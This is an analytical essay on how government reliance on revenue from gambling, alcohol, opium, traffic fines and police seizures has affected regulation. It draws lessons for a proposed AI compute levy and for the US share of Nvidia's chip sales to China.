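British campaigners also disagreed about whether gambling money should fund treatment for gambling harm. For years, research, education and treatment relied on voluntary donations from the industry, although the government had the power to make companies pay. In 2017–18 the donations came to £8 million, or about 12 pence a person. New Zealand, where the law requires efforts to reduce harm, was spending the equivalent of nearly £2 a person.

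Supporters of a compulsory levy on gambling companies wanted it to raise more money and give the companies less influence. A company that donates voluntarily can give less after a study it dislikes, or favour researchers who blame gamblers' self-control rather than the design of the games. The Lancet commission recommended moving rapidly away from industry funding for research and treatment, and increasing funding from independent sources. Britain introduced its levy in April 2025, at rates from 0.1% to 1.1% of what companies win from customers. The government expected it to raise about £100 million a year, more than ten times the earlier donations, and public bodies now decide how to spend the money.

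Some people who wanted stricter regulation opposed the levy. van Schalkwyk, Thomas and colleagues (2023) argued against it on public-health grounds in *Statutory levy on gambling may do more harm than good*, while the government was still considering it. A 2021 paper that van Schalkwyk wrote with another group of researchers helps to explain the concern. They argued that the industry advertises its contributions to good causes, and that these contributions create dependencies and conflicts of interest. They also criticised policies that focus on treating or educating individuals, because such policies draw attention away from harmful products. By that reasoning, a levy could do harm even if it paid for good clinics, because it could make the industry look responsible and stricter rules seem less urgent.

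A compulsory levy partly resolves this objection, because companies can no longer threaten to withhold the money and don't choose who receives it. But the amount raised still depends on how much gamblers lose, so a successful prevention programme would reduce its own funding. An AI safety agency funded by a compute levy would face the same problem.

If gamblers' losses on online casino games fell by £1 billion, the levy would raise £11 million less at its top rate, while the Treasury would lose £400 million in duty. The Treasury therefore has a far larger stake in continued gambling than the clinics funded by the levy. A clinic is more dependent, though, because it may have no other income. Leaving aside whether the earmarked money adds to what the government would have spent anyway, a fixed budget would protect the clinics better than a percentage of losses does.

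### When the government runs the games

A government that runs gambling itself keeps the profit as well as any tax. In British Columbia, a public corporation manages most commercial gambling, and its mandate includes "enhancing the financial performance, integrity, efficiency, and sustainability" of the industry. Cardus reports that the province's first payment from gambling, through a lottery it began sharing with its neighbours in 1974, was C$1.5 million. In 2018–19 the corporation paid the province C$1.4 billion, nearly 2.5% of public funds. Slot machines produced 55% of what the corporation kept after paying prizes.

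The corporation introduced a responsible-gambling programme in 2009 and online casino games a year later. This expansion diluted the protection, because a public body was making gambling easier while trying to reduce its harm. The corporation could reply that people would otherwise use foreign websites with weaker protection. A separate government branch regulates the corporation, which should help, but both ultimately answer to a government that needs the money. Canadian provinces have not always put revenue first. Nova Scotia introduced protections for people who use gambling machines, and Deloitte reports that about 10% of the players in a long-running survey had stopped using the machines by the next round.

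Dependence on gambling revenue spread further in Finland. The state monopoly, Veikkaus, used to pay about €1 billion a year to sport, the arts, science, youth work and welfare charities. The Academy of Finland, which funds university research, received a substantial part of its budget from gambling, so even researchers who studied gambling's harms could depend on the proceeds. Stricter rules therefore threatened the funding of all these recipients as well as the finance ministry's revenue.

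Finland nevertheless tightened its rules while this system was in place. It made people who played gambling machines identify themselves and introduced compulsory loss limits. When gambling income fell, the government used other money to support the organisations that had relied on that income, and since 2024 it has funded them from the general budget. Their funding no longer falls automatically when people gamble less, but they now compete with everything else the government pays for.

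From July 2027, Finland will license private companies to offer online betting and casino games, after Veikkaus lost many online customers to foreign sites. Veikkaus will keep its monopoly on lotteries and physical slot machines. Licensing may bring more gambling under Finnish rules, but the state will also collect tax from companies competing to attract players. Funding charities from the general budget has made them less dependent on gambling, but the treasury still has a financial interest in it.

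Norway is the strongest counterexample. In 2007 it banned its existing slot machines, and the state gambling company later installed less harmful ones that required a player card and had default loss limits. The share of people playing machines fell from 19% two years before the reform to 2% five years after it, according to Deloitte. The government accepted this drop even though it stood to earn money from the new machines.

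The 17-point fall is large enough to show that a state with gambling income will not always protect that income. The fall can't be credited to player cards alone, because Norway also cut the number of machines and changed where people could find them. It also doesn't show how much harm fell, because some former players may have moved to other games. Norway's treasury had less of its own revenue to give up than the Australian states did, because charities and private operators had taken most of the profit from the old machines.

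## What did alcohol and opium monopolies do when restraint cost them money?

More than a century before Norway gave up its old slot machines, its towns faced a similar choice over spirits. Sweden, Russia and the British colony that included Singapore faced similar choices. In each place, public bodies sold a harmful product or controlled who sold it, so they lost revenue when people consumed less. These cases run for decades, long enough to show whether a government that gave up the money later went back for it, as Russia did twice.

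### The Gothenburg system

In 1865 the Swedish city of Gothenburg gave its spirits licences to a single company. Shareholders received a modest, capped return, and the rest of the profit went to the public. Unlike a publican who keeps the profit, a manager on a fixed salary has no reason to serve a man who is already drunk or to let him drink on credit. Other Swedish towns copied the arrangement, and from the 1870s Norwegian towns set up similar companies, called *samlag*.

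The system removed the publicans' profit motive for selling alcohol but gave one to the towns. Gothenburg put the profit into the town budget, which helped keep local taxes down. Ratepayers therefore gained from sales at the company's bars even if they never drank there, and temperance campaigners complained that the towns had grown fond of the income.

A Swedish law of 1874 sent part of the profit from alcohol to the state and to county farming societies, but the towns kept most of it, so their financial stake in drinking shrank only a little. In the early twentieth century, parliament moved the profit to the national treasury, and sales rules then became much stricter. Until 1955, the Bratt system limited each customer's purchases of spirits with a ration book. Taking the money away from the towns may have made rationing easier to accept. But rationing was also the moderate alternative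 to prohibition, which voters rejected by only 51% to 49% in a 1922 referendum.

Norway's companies at first gave their profits to charities and to public projects that local taxes did not already pay for. This kept the money out of the town budget, but the recipients came to rely on it, much as community groups in New South Wales rely on clubs' gambling machine money. An 1894 law then directed most of the profit to the state and let the adult residents of each town, including women, vote on whether to keep the company. By the end of the decade, about half of the towns with a company had voted to close it. A town that closed its company now gave up only a small share of the profit, which should have made the vote easier. Because the two changes came together, nobody can tell how many towns would have voted the same way with all of the income at stake.

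### State shops that don't chase sales

Sweden, Norway, Finland and Iceland still reserve most shop sales of stronger alcohol for state-owned chains. Sweden's chain, Systembolaget, has a mandate to limit the harm from alcohol and to sell it without trying to maximise profit. Its shops close on Sundays, offer no bulk discounts and may not favour one producer's brands over another's.

The mandate removes the shop's profit motive, but the government still collects money from alcohol. As with state cigarette companies, a government that sold the chain would lose the profits but keep the duty, which would bring in more if people then drank more. Alcohol duty is a small part of these countries' revenue, so restraint is easier to afford.

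In 1969 Finland let private grocers sell medium-strength beer, and total alcohol consumption rose by almost half within a year. Grocery sales don't explain the whole rise, because Finland also lowered the age limit and opened state alcohol shops in rural areas that had never had one. The episode still suggests that making alcohol easier to buy can increase drinking, but it involved beer in a country where alcohol had been hard to get, so selling off a whole state chain today could have a larger or smaller effect. Finland let grocers sell stronger drinks in 2018 and again in 2024, and shoppers and retailers had at least as much to gain from those changes as the treasury did.

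### Vodka and the Russian budget

Russia's government depended on alcohol revenue far more heavily. It repeatedly raised the excise between 1870 and 1894, then took over the vodka trade between 1895 and 1901. In *Alcohol and alcohol policy in Russia over the last 150 years*, Andreev and Churilova (2024) report that neither step reduced drinking, because illegal producers and sellers undermined both. They write that Russian alcohol policy had so little lasting success over those 150 years partly because governments were trying to protect health and raise more money from alcohol at the same time.

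By 1913 vodka supplied roughly a quarter of Russian state revenue. In January 1914 Nicholas II replaced his finance minister and told the successor that the treasury should not depend on the ruin of the tsar's subjects. When war came, a 1908 rule stopped alcohol sales during mobilisation, and in August 1914 the government extended the ban on vodka and wine until the end of the war. Andreev and Churilova cite the psychiatrist Vvedensky, who reported in 1915 that new cases of alcoholism had fallen sharply. He also saw a considerable rise in poisonings from alcohol substitutes, as home distilling and illegal factories spread.

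The Soviet government kept restrictions for several years but brought back full-strength vodka in 1925. It later promoted vodka outright to raise revenue. In 1930 Stalin wrote to Molotov that the state should produce as much vodka as possible to pay for a larger army.

Official alcohol production doubled between 1960 and 1984, as Nemtsov reports in *Mortality in Russia in Light of the Reduction in Alcohol Consumption*. In 1979 alcohol taxes brought in 25.4 billion roubles, more than income tax, according to von Geldern's essay *Gorbachev's Anti-Alcohol Campaign*. Soviet leaders tried seven times between 1948 and 1974 to reduce drinking. A 1972 directive, for example, raised prices and limited sales to between 11 am and 7 pm, but *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia* finds no noticeable effect on deaths.

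### The 1985 campaign

Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign, which differed in scale, began on 1 June 1985, less than three months after he took power, and few people expected it. Malkova (2024) points out that the state could act quickly because it controlled production, shops and prices. It closed outlets, shortened opening hours, cut production and raised prices by 25% in 1985 alone.

At the height of the campaign, official sales were down by as much as two thirds. Total drinking fell much less, because people made their own spirits (*samogon*). Nemtsov (2002), in *Alcohol related human losses in Russia in the 1980s and 1990s*, estimates that consumption in Russia fell 26%, from 14.2 litres of pure alcohol a person in 1984 to 10.5 litres in 1986.

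Even that smaller fall saved hundreds of thousands of lives a year, according to two estimates. In *The end of the Soviet Union's anti-alcohol campaign*, Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013) used records going back to 1970 to compare deaths in heavy-drinking and lighter-drinking regions before, during and after the campaign. They expected it to have the most effect where people drank the most. They associate the campaign with about 400,000 fewer deaths a year, or 24% of the earlier death rate. Nemtsov compared actual deaths with the number expected without the campaign and estimated that it saved 1.22 million people from 1986 to 1991, or about 200,000 a year.

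The cost to the treasury was also large. In February 1988 Gorbachev told party leaders that lower alcohol sales had cost the state more than 37 billion roubles in three years. (The Moscow Times' *30 Years On, Gorbachev Rues Running of His Soviet Anti-Alcohol Campaign* repeats a newspaper's lower figure of 20 billion.) Gorbachev's figure is about 12 billion roubles a year, or between 30,000 and 60,000 roubles for each death avoided, at a time when an average Soviet worker earned about 2,400 roubles a year. The per-death figures are overestimates, because the lost revenue covers the whole Soviet Union and the deaths only Russia. Most of the money wasn't lost to society, since people who bought less vodka kept it, but the treasury had no easy way to get it back.

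### Why the campaign ended

The Soviet anti-alcohol campaign officially ended in October 1988, though Malkova notes that in practice it lasted until at least 1990. Its end is one of the better-documented cases of a government giving up restraint for money. The CIA's *USSR* (1988), a paper on the Soviet budget written that June, estimated that the deficit had grown from 11 billion roubles in 1984 to 64 billion in 1987. The campaign had cut alcohol tax revenue by about 30%, and this loss accounted for perhaps a quarter of the increase in the deficit. Oil prices had also collapsed, and Gorbachev had sharply increased state investment.

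The CIA considered how the Soviet government could close its budget deficit. Abolishing food subsidies alone would have been enough, but Soviet leaders had watched higher prices set off unrest in Poland. Cuts to defence or investment would have angered powerful groups, and taxes would have had to rise a great deal. The only two options that avoided hurting an important interest were importing more consumer goods, which meant foreign debt, and selling more alcohol. The CIA judged that backing off the anti-alcohol campaign was the quickest way to raise revenue from consumer goods, and reported that the leadership was considering longer opening hours for liquor shops. This is revenue dependence in the strict sense, because lost alcohol revenue had caused only part of the deficit but was the part the government could most easily reverse.

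Nemtsov says that the state expanded its sales in 1988 because of the deficit. But there were other reasons to retreat. Police arrested 390,000 people for home distilling in roughly the first ten months of 1987, compared with fewer than 70,000 in all of 1985, and thieves and distillers helped to make sugar scarce. In May 1988 the newspaper *Izvestiya* argued that public grumbling about the campaign was more dangerous than drunkenness. Deaths had already begun to rise again in 1987, before the state relaxed its rules, so the campaign was costing as much as ever and achieving less. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* puts more weight on leaders' inattention, saying that a policy run from the top became ineffective while they dealt with other problems. The deficit probably determined when the state retreated, but a solvent government might eventually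 have given up too.

Researchers dispute how many people died because of the retreat. *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, a working paper version of the regional study, attributes between 32% and 49% of the surge in Russian deaths in the early 1990s to the campaign's end. Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021) reworked the same data in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?* and also found that regions where drinking fell further had fewer deaths during the campaign. But when they separated the eastern regions from the rest of Russia, where four fifths of the population lived, the evidence for a later rebound largely disappeared. They note that deaths also rose in Hungary, which had no such campaign, and blame rapid privatisation instead. The evidence that the campaign saved lives is therefore much stronger than the evidence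 that ending it caused the later surge in deaths.

Russia in the 1990s also complicates the idea that a government's desire for revenue keeps people drinking. Consumption reached a record 18 litres a person in 1994, when the state was losing control of the alcohol trade and collecting very little from it. Legal producers' share of the market fell from 80% in 1992 to 15% in 1997, and alcohol excise fell from 0.72% to 0.30% of GDP.

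After 2000 the government set out to recover the money. It forced several hundred alcohol producers into bankruptcy, believing that small firms supplied the illegal market, and later raised excise taxes and set a minimum price for vodka. Nemtsov argues that the aim was to raise revenue and that this largely failed because many drinkers switched to untaxed alcohol. But the disruption made alcohol harder to get, and drinking and deaths both fell from 2004 onward, a mostly unintended benefit of the policy.

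### Opium in the Straits Settlements

The Straits Settlements, a British colony made up of Singapore, Penang and Melaka, relied on opium even more than Russia relied on vodka. At its nineteenth-century peak, opium supplied over half of the colony's revenue. The government at first auctioned the selling rights to private merchants, then set up its own monopoly after 1909. Opium still brought in 55% of revenue in the early 1920s, according to *The Sticky Problem of Opium Revenue* (Kim 2020).

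Officials worried about this dependence long before they acted on it, and they knew little about the trade. In 1903 the governor, Frank Swettenham, admitted to London that no department had studied how the merchants' opium business worked. When people in Singapore and Penang protested against opium in 1906, a senior official doubted that the movement was really local and attributed it to missionaries and "zealous and religious people". Europeans also told themselves that opium did less harm to Asians. These beliefs made it easier to keep relying on opium revenue, though officials may have held them sincerely, and racial prejudice was common well outside the treasury. A low estimate of AI risk could similarly make it easier for a government to keep relying on revenue from a compute levy.

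The officials also looked for other taxes and found none that would raise enough money. They considered kerosene, tobacco, alcohol, stamp and inheritance taxes, and a state monopoly on pawnbroking. A poll tax on Chinese migrants would have needed to be $10 or $15 a head in the local currency. A representative of the Chamber of Commerce warned that an income tax would drive away "capital business, trade and people".

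At a conference in Geneva in 1924–25, other delegates accused Britain of delaying reform for the sake of money, and London pressed the colony to show that it could manage without opium. In August 1925 the colony's financial adviser, Arthur Pountney, proposed an Opium Revenue Replacement Reserve Fund. The government would put in $30 million from its currency surplus, add the equivalent of 10% of its revenue each year, and let the interest accumulate.

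Pountney's projections assumed a return of 4%. They fit this formula, with payments of about $2.75 million a year:

fund after *n* years = 30 × 1.04ⁿ + 2.75 × (1.04ⁿ − 1) / 0.04

| Years | Size of the fund | Yearly income at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $51 million | $2.05 million |
| 10 | $78 million | $3.1 million |
| 15 | $109 million | $4.36 million |
| 20 | $148 million | $5.9 million |

If $2.75 million was a tenth of the colony's revenue and opium still supplied 55%, opium brought in about $15 million a year. After 20 years the fund would have replaced only about two fifths of that. Pountney's hope that it would come close to the whole sum "within a reasonable time" looks optimistic. But the yearly payments also helped by making the government practise spending less than it collected.

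Some critics warned that the money would tempt departments to waste or divert it, and the Chamber of Commerce objected to putting future generations ahead of people in need now. Officials in London suspected that the colony wanted to live on its savings like a landlord. Supporters admired the fund as proof that Britain was serious, and it did help Britain's reputation while legal sales continued.

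Within ten years the fund was worth $62 million, mostly in the bonds of other British colonies. At 4% that would have yielded about $2.5 million a year, less than Pountney had projected. The Japanese occupation of Singapore in 1942 disrupted the plan. Opium was sold under Japanese rule while the fund stayed in London. The British did not rebuild the opium monopoly when they returned, and in 1951 a new law made smoking opium punishable by prison.

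The critics were right about diversion. In 1952 a doctor on the Legislative Council, Charles Paglar, asked for some of the $55 million then in the fund to treat people addicted to opium. The government refused. A year later it moved the money into a general reserve for development, and by 1959 nobody could trace it to opium. The fund still gave the post-war government a large sum that didn't depend on selling the drug. A similar reserve could also work for a compute levy, if the law specified more clearly who could spend it.

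Historians disagree about how much such officials mattered. Berridge (2021), reviewing Kim's book *Empires of Vice*, lists the usual explanations for the end of legal opium: medical opinion, moral campaigns and controls under the League of Nations. Kim disputes that doctors or moral crusaders brought it about, and gives more weight to administrators like Pountney. Both accounts help explain what happened in the Straits Settlements, where the government acted in response to foreign criticism and Pountney provided a way to do so without an immediate budget shortfall.

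### Why some governments could give up the money

Having time to prepare made a large difference. Russia gave up its vodka revenue almost overnight in 1914 and a large part of it in 1985, both times without a replacement ready, and both times it reversed course. Gorbachev said in 2015 that the campaign should have been gradual and should not have taken "an axe to the head". The Straits Settlements spent years preparing and did not return to selling opium. This comparison makes the fund look more effective than it was, because a war and an occupation came between the preparation and the end of sales, and Britain would have faced international criticism if it had resumed them.

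Restraint was also easier when the people making the decision stood to lose little revenue. Norwegian voters could close their town's spirits company after 1894 at little loss to the town, because most of the profit already went elsewhere. Soviet leaders, by contrast, set the rules for alcohol, ran the shops and had to fund the budget, so if one part of the government restricted sales, the rest lost revenue.

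The Nordic governments have had the easiest task, since they never had to give up alcohol revenue. They tax each bottle heavily and let the shops sell fewer, and the revenue at stake is small enough for a finance ministry to tolerate. A compute levy would also raise little at first, when no programmes relied on it, but its revenue could grow much faster than alcohol duty ever has.

Restraint was hardest to maintain when people could switch to illegal substitutes. Singapore still had at least 2,000 illegal opium saloons in 1952. In the Soviet Union, whenever home-distilled liquor replaced a legal bottle, the treasury lost the tax and the drinker's health improved little or not at all.

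## Is it the money that weakens protection, or something else?

The historical cases rarely show why a government retreated, because a large industry gives a government several reasons to regulate it lightly. A country with many smokers or gamblers collects more tax from them, but it also has more jobs that depend on the product, better-funded lobbyists, and more voters who want to keep smoking or gambling. These pressures tend to grow together, and some ministers also oppose restrictions on principle. Weak rules in a country that earns a lot from tobacco could therefore have any of these causes.

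The way people choose cases adds to the problem. Suppose 20 out of 100 governments that depend on gambling revenue weaken their rules, and so do 20 out of 100 that don't depend on it. The revenue has made no difference. But anyone who collects examples of dependent governments weakening their rules will find 20 of them, each with a deficit or a minister's remark that seems to explain it. The other 80 are harder to notice, because a government that keeps its rules and loses some revenue gives journalists and historians little to write about.

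A better test compares officials who face similar pressures but have different amounts of money at stake. The best attempts study police in North America, who can raise money by fining drivers and seizing property. No industry sells speeding, so lobbying complicates these comparisons much less than it does those involving cigarettes or slot machines.

### Traffic fines in places short of money

Police in North Carolina issued significantly more traffic tickets in the year after local revenue fell, according to Garrett and Wagner's *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (2009), a study of the state's counties from 1990 to 2003. Ticketing did not drop after revenue rose. The increase was modest. Garrett and Wagner estimate that a 10% steeper fall in revenue raised the growth rate of tickets by 6.4%, so a county where tickets would have grown by 10% would see them grow by 10.64%.

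The study follows the same counties over time, so permanent differences between them can't explain the result. A more serious difficulty is that North Carolina's constitution reserves the proceeds of fines for public schools. *We are NOT Ferguson* (Denning 2015) points out that neither the judge nor the city that employs the officer profits directly from a speeding ticket. Counties help pay for schools, so fines may still ease their budgets. But a local slump could also change how people drive, or give police chiefs a reason to show that their officers are busy.

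A map published by NC Rabbit Hole marks towns that get a significant part of their budget from traffic fines and fees. Many are in South Carolina, Georgia and Tennessee, and none are in North Carolina. That is almost true by definition, because North Carolina towns can't depend on money they aren't allowed to keep, and the map doesn't show whether the state's police enforce the law better. Other states have tried to limit the revenue instead of redirecting it. *Local Government Dependence on Criminal Justice Revenue and Emerging Constraints* (Graham and Makowsky, 2021) reports that Missouri, Georgia, Maryland and Texas all cap what local governments may raise from fines, but that there are ways round the caps and states often fail to enforce them. It also cites a count of 80 American local governments that get more than half of their general revenue from fines and similar charges.

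Massachusetts offers a cleaner test, because its towns keep half of the money from speeding fines. State law limits how much property tax a town can raise unless voters approve an increase. An officer who stops a speeding driver can choose between a fine and a warning with no consequences. *Political Economy at Any Speed* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2007) examined all speeding stops outside Boston in April and May 2001. Police fined 46% of the drivers overall. In towns where voters had rejected a tax increase, local police were 28 percentage points more likely to fine a driver.

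Drivers from out of town, who couldn't vote in local elections, bore the increase. State troopers, who don't work for the town, reacted less to its failed tax vote, though the difference was only marginally significant. Both findings fit a revenue motive better than a general concern about speeding. However, two months is a short period, and towns that reject tax increases may differ from their neighbours in other ways. Such towns are also rare, making up only 18 of the 338 in a longer dataset that Makowsky and Stratmann used later.

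It is also not obvious why a town's budget should matter to an officer writing tickets. LSE's *Police issue more traffic tickets when cities need revenue* (2023) notes that the details of how officers respond to fiscal stress remain unclear. Makowsky and Stratmann suggest that the pressure reaches officers through the police chief, who is appointed by an elected board and evaluates officers partly by the tickets they write.

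### More fines, fewer crashes

The extra fines appear to have made the roads safer. In *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (2008), Makowsky and Stratmann studied Massachusetts again, using data from April 2001 to January 2003. Simply comparing towns would be misleading because dangerous roads produce both more tickets and more crashes, so they used the property-tax votes to isolate the tickets that towns issued because they were short of money.

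They estimate that 100 extra tickets prevented about 14 crashes and six injuries. This is a large effect, since the average town had 82 tickets and 37 crashes a month. The results for deaths were inconclusive. The method assumes that a town's budget trouble affects crashes only through tickets. If the town also repaired fewer roads, the true benefit of ticketing would be larger than the estimate. It would be smaller if people drove less there for reasons not captured in the data. A Canadian study by Harvey, which Graham and Makowsky summarise, also finds more police effort and safer driving in Saskatchewan towns that keep more of the fine revenue.

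The need for money can therefore improve enforcement, but it gives a town no reason to end speeding altogether. Suppose 1,000 drivers a month would speed on a road if nobody enforced the limit, and 50 of them slow down for each percentage point added to the chance of a $100 fine.

| Chance of a fine | Drivers still speeding | Drivers fined | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 800 | 32 | $3,200 |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | $5,000 |
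| 16% | 200 | 32 | $3,200 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | $0 |

A town that fines 4% of speeding drivers could raise more money by fining 10%, and 300 drivers would slow down as a result. Fining 16% would slow down another 300, but revenue would fall back to its original level. Speed bumps that stopped all speeding would eliminate the revenue entirely. A finance ministry that relied on a compute levy would have the same reasons to support inspections and oppose bans.

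### Police who keep what they seize

To encourage American police to pursue drug cases, federal and state laws began in the 1980s to let them keep much of the property they seized in those cases. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2004) examined the results using federal seizure data from 48 states and state records from five, mostly from the 1990s.

County governments, which help to fund the police, took much of the benefit for themselves. Each dollar police seized through the federal programme was associated with a cut of $1.31 to $1.55 in the county's own police funding the next year. When Baicker and Jacobson allowed for separate trends in each state, the estimates fell to around a dollar and became less certain. Counties with larger deficits made larger cuts, taking back roughly another 70 cents of each dollar seized for every additional $100 of deficit per resident.

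Police responded to the seized money they could actually keep. Where state law gave them a share ten percentage points higher, they seized about 19 cents more per resident under the state's programme, and another nine cents where counties took little of the money back. Average seizures under these programmes were only $1.14 per resident. Drug arrests were also higher where the legal share was higher, but only in states where counties let police keep the gains. In those states, a larger proportion of the arrests were for possession rather than sale. Baicker and Jacobson give an example from New York in the 1980s, when police had orders to set up roadblocks on the southbound side of a highway, where buyers carried cash, instead of the northbound side, where sellers carried drugs.

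The evidence on police behaviour is weaker than the evidence on county budgets. The states' sharing rules didn't change during the study, so the estimates of police behaviour come from comparing states that differ in many other ways. The budget finding is also open to question, because police might seize more when they expect a cut. To check this, Baicker and Jacobson looked at mayoral election years, when police budgets tend to rise for political reasons. An extra dollar of funding reduced seizures by only about six cents, too little to explain budget cuts of a dollar or more.

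Other researchers disagree about how strongly police respond. Graham and Makowsky list a study by Bishopp and Worrall that found no link between forfeiture laws and drug arrests, and one by Kelly and Kole that found only weak evidence that forfeiture changes police behaviour.

Kantor and colleagues studied a 1984 change in federal law that let police hand seized property to a federal agency and get most of the proceeds back (up to 90% at first, and up to 80% from 1990), even in states whose own laws let them keep little. In those states, drug arrests rose by 37% and reported crime fell by 17%, but road deaths rose by 22%, probably because police moved from the roads to drug work. Similarly, Goldstein and colleagues found that police solve fewer violent and property crimes in towns that get more of their revenue from fines and fees.

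### The missing studies of tobacco, alcohol and gambling

There are few studies of the products that governments tax most heavily, and they are weak by comparison. The best-designed one is probably a study that compared American states that sold their tobacco settlement income with states that kept it. It found the opposite of what the revenue theory predicts.

*Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, a study of 30 countries, tested the hypothesis that tobacco companies have more influence over policy where the government owns one of them. Scores for industry interference were not significantly higher in those countries. But few countries in the sample had a state-owned company, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The scores also don't measure how strict a country's laws are.

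Tobacconomics' *Better Cigarette Tax Policy Increases Tax Revenues* makes a larger comparison, covering 70 countries between 2014 and 2018. It finds that each extra point on a scorecard of cigarette tax policy is associated with $11.57 more tobacco revenue per person. This supports the view that a government short of money has reason to tax cigarettes well. It doesn't show what happens to other rules, such as limits on shops or nicotine, once the government relies on the money.

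For alcohol and gambling, the evidence is mainly histories of single countries and comparisons between a few places, such as Western Australia and its neighbours. Nobody seems to have published a convincing study, which would follow many governments for decades and look at what they did when alcohol or gambling revenue became more important for an unrelated reason, such as a fall in the oil price.

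### Grading the four forms of dilution

The grades below concern whether the need for revenue causes each form of dilution, not how often it happens.

| Form of dilution | Evidence that revenue causes it | Best evidence for | Best evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rates | Weak | Calls to cut Australia's very high tobacco tax as revenue falls | American states raised tobacco taxes when budgets were short |
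| Softer rules | Moderate | New Zealand's smokefree repeal, the Philip Morris appeal bond, the end of the Soviet alcohol campaign | Norway and Finland tightened gambling rules despite the cost |
| Lax enforcement | Mixed | Police neglect work that brings in no money | Massachusetts towns short of money fined more drivers |
| Promotion | Moderate if the state is the seller, weak otherwise | Soviet vodka, online casino games in British Columbia | Sweden's state alcohol shops |

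Softer rules get the higher grade because officials in New Zealand and in the Philip Morris case cited the money themselves. But New Zealand's coalition partners had other reasons to want the repeal, and the Soviet campaign was already unpopular. The need for money seems to have influenced when governments retreated and which rule they gave up more than whether they wanted to retreat.

The grade for lax enforcement is mixed because the studies, though the most rigorous in this table, disagree about the direction of the effect. Revenue strengthens enforcement where an offence brings in money and can weaken it elsewhere. In compute policy, an agency under pressure to raise money might check companies' FLOP counts well but neglect to check whether their models are safe, because only the FLOP checks would raise revenue.

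The grade for promotion rests on a few cases in which the state sold the product, and no controlled study supports it. A compute levy would not by itself make the state a seller of compute.

### A few powerful payers

The studies of fines involve thousands of drivers, most of whom have no influence over the town that fines them. A compute levy would have only a few payers, all well known to ministers. Numbers such as the 28 percentage points in Massachusetts therefore can't be applied to the levy, and even the direction of the effect might change.

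Officials who need money appear to prefer taking it from people who can't hurt them. Makowsky and Stratmann found that Massachusetts police fined drivers less often in towns where more people worked in tourism, although the data covered only about 15% of the stops. In 57 California counties from 2003 to 2020, income from traffic fines dropped temporarily when sheriffs were up for election, according to a study reported in PsyPost's *Are sheriffs easing off traffic tickets to sway voters?*. *To Serve and Collect*, a national study, found that arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs, drink-driving and prostitution rose with local deficits in places where officials could more easily keep forfeited property. Arrests of white people for drugs and drink-driving did not change, according to Graham and Makowsky, though their arrests for prostitution also rose.

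AI developers resemble the tourists and voters in these studies more than the drivers passing through. They employ people, attract investment and can move some of their training abroad. A revenue motive would therefore probably strengthen enforcement less for a compute levy than it did for speeding.

The amounts at stake would give the government a reason to audit carefully. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a company that understated a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by 10% would avoid $100 million in tax. Finding one such error could pay for a large team of auditors, whereas a speeding ticket brings in about $120. Auditors would also have only a few companies to examine. These advantages may not be enough to overcome the companies' influence, especially if the auditors answer to the ministers whom the companies lobby.

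The risk of softer rules is greater when few companies pay the tax than when many do. If 10,000 people pay equal shares of a tax and one stops, the treasury loses 0.01% of the revenue. If five companies pay equal shares and a regulator halts training at one of them, the treasury loses 20%. The company can point this out to the finance minister before the regulator decides. The closest historical parallel is Philip Morris's warning to the states about its settlement payment.

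In that situation, money and lobbying are no longer separate explanations. The revenue gives the company's lobbyists an argument that appeals to a minister who has no interest in AI, and they make sure the minister hears it. If the treasury kept none of the levy, the companies would lose that argument but could still talk about jobs, investment and foreign competition. In Australia, pubs and clubs defeated a federal limit on gambling losses even though the taxes on their machines went to the states.

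## Do governments already gain money from more AI computing power?

Governments already gain money when AI computing power grows, though mostly from chips and data centres rather than training. The US government has taken a share of the price of Nvidia chips bound for China, and some American counties depend on taxes on the computers inside data centres. The chip deal is the closest existing parallel to the danger described so far, because the government took payment for allowing sales it had restricted for national security. The payer was also the kind a compute levy would have, a single powerful company with direct access to the president.

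### How the US share rose from 15% to 25%

For several years the US government has limited exports of advanced chips to China, partly to keep Chinese companies and the Chinese military from gaining the computing power for advanced AI. In response, Nvidia designed weaker chips that met the limits, including the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it no longer needed, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

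The government relented within months. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from these sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China, and that the US government would take 25%. The H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, but Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* that it was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China.

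Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that Trump "started at 50 percent" in their bargaining over Nvidia's China chip sales, according to the transcript quoted in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Huang thought that was too high and suggested 15%, then accepted Trump's decision on 25%. Asked about Blackwell, a more advanced line of chips, Huang said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same fee on those.

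The US government could not simply charge Nvidia for exporting chips, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and federal law forbids fees for considering export licences. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*, 2026). *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that the administration devised the 25% charge after Teter's warning.

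For the H200, the government used an import tariff. Nvidia's chips come mainly from Asia, and the H200 licences require them to pass through the United States for inspection before they go to a Chinese customer. They incur a 25% tariff on entry. The inspection is a security measure, but it also makes the chips taxable, so in this one respect the revenue gives the government a reason to keep a safeguard.

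### Was security for sale?

Critics said from the start that the government was risking national security for revenue. After the 15% deal, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, said, "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue." Meeks said after Huang's interview that the administration had put national security "up for sale".

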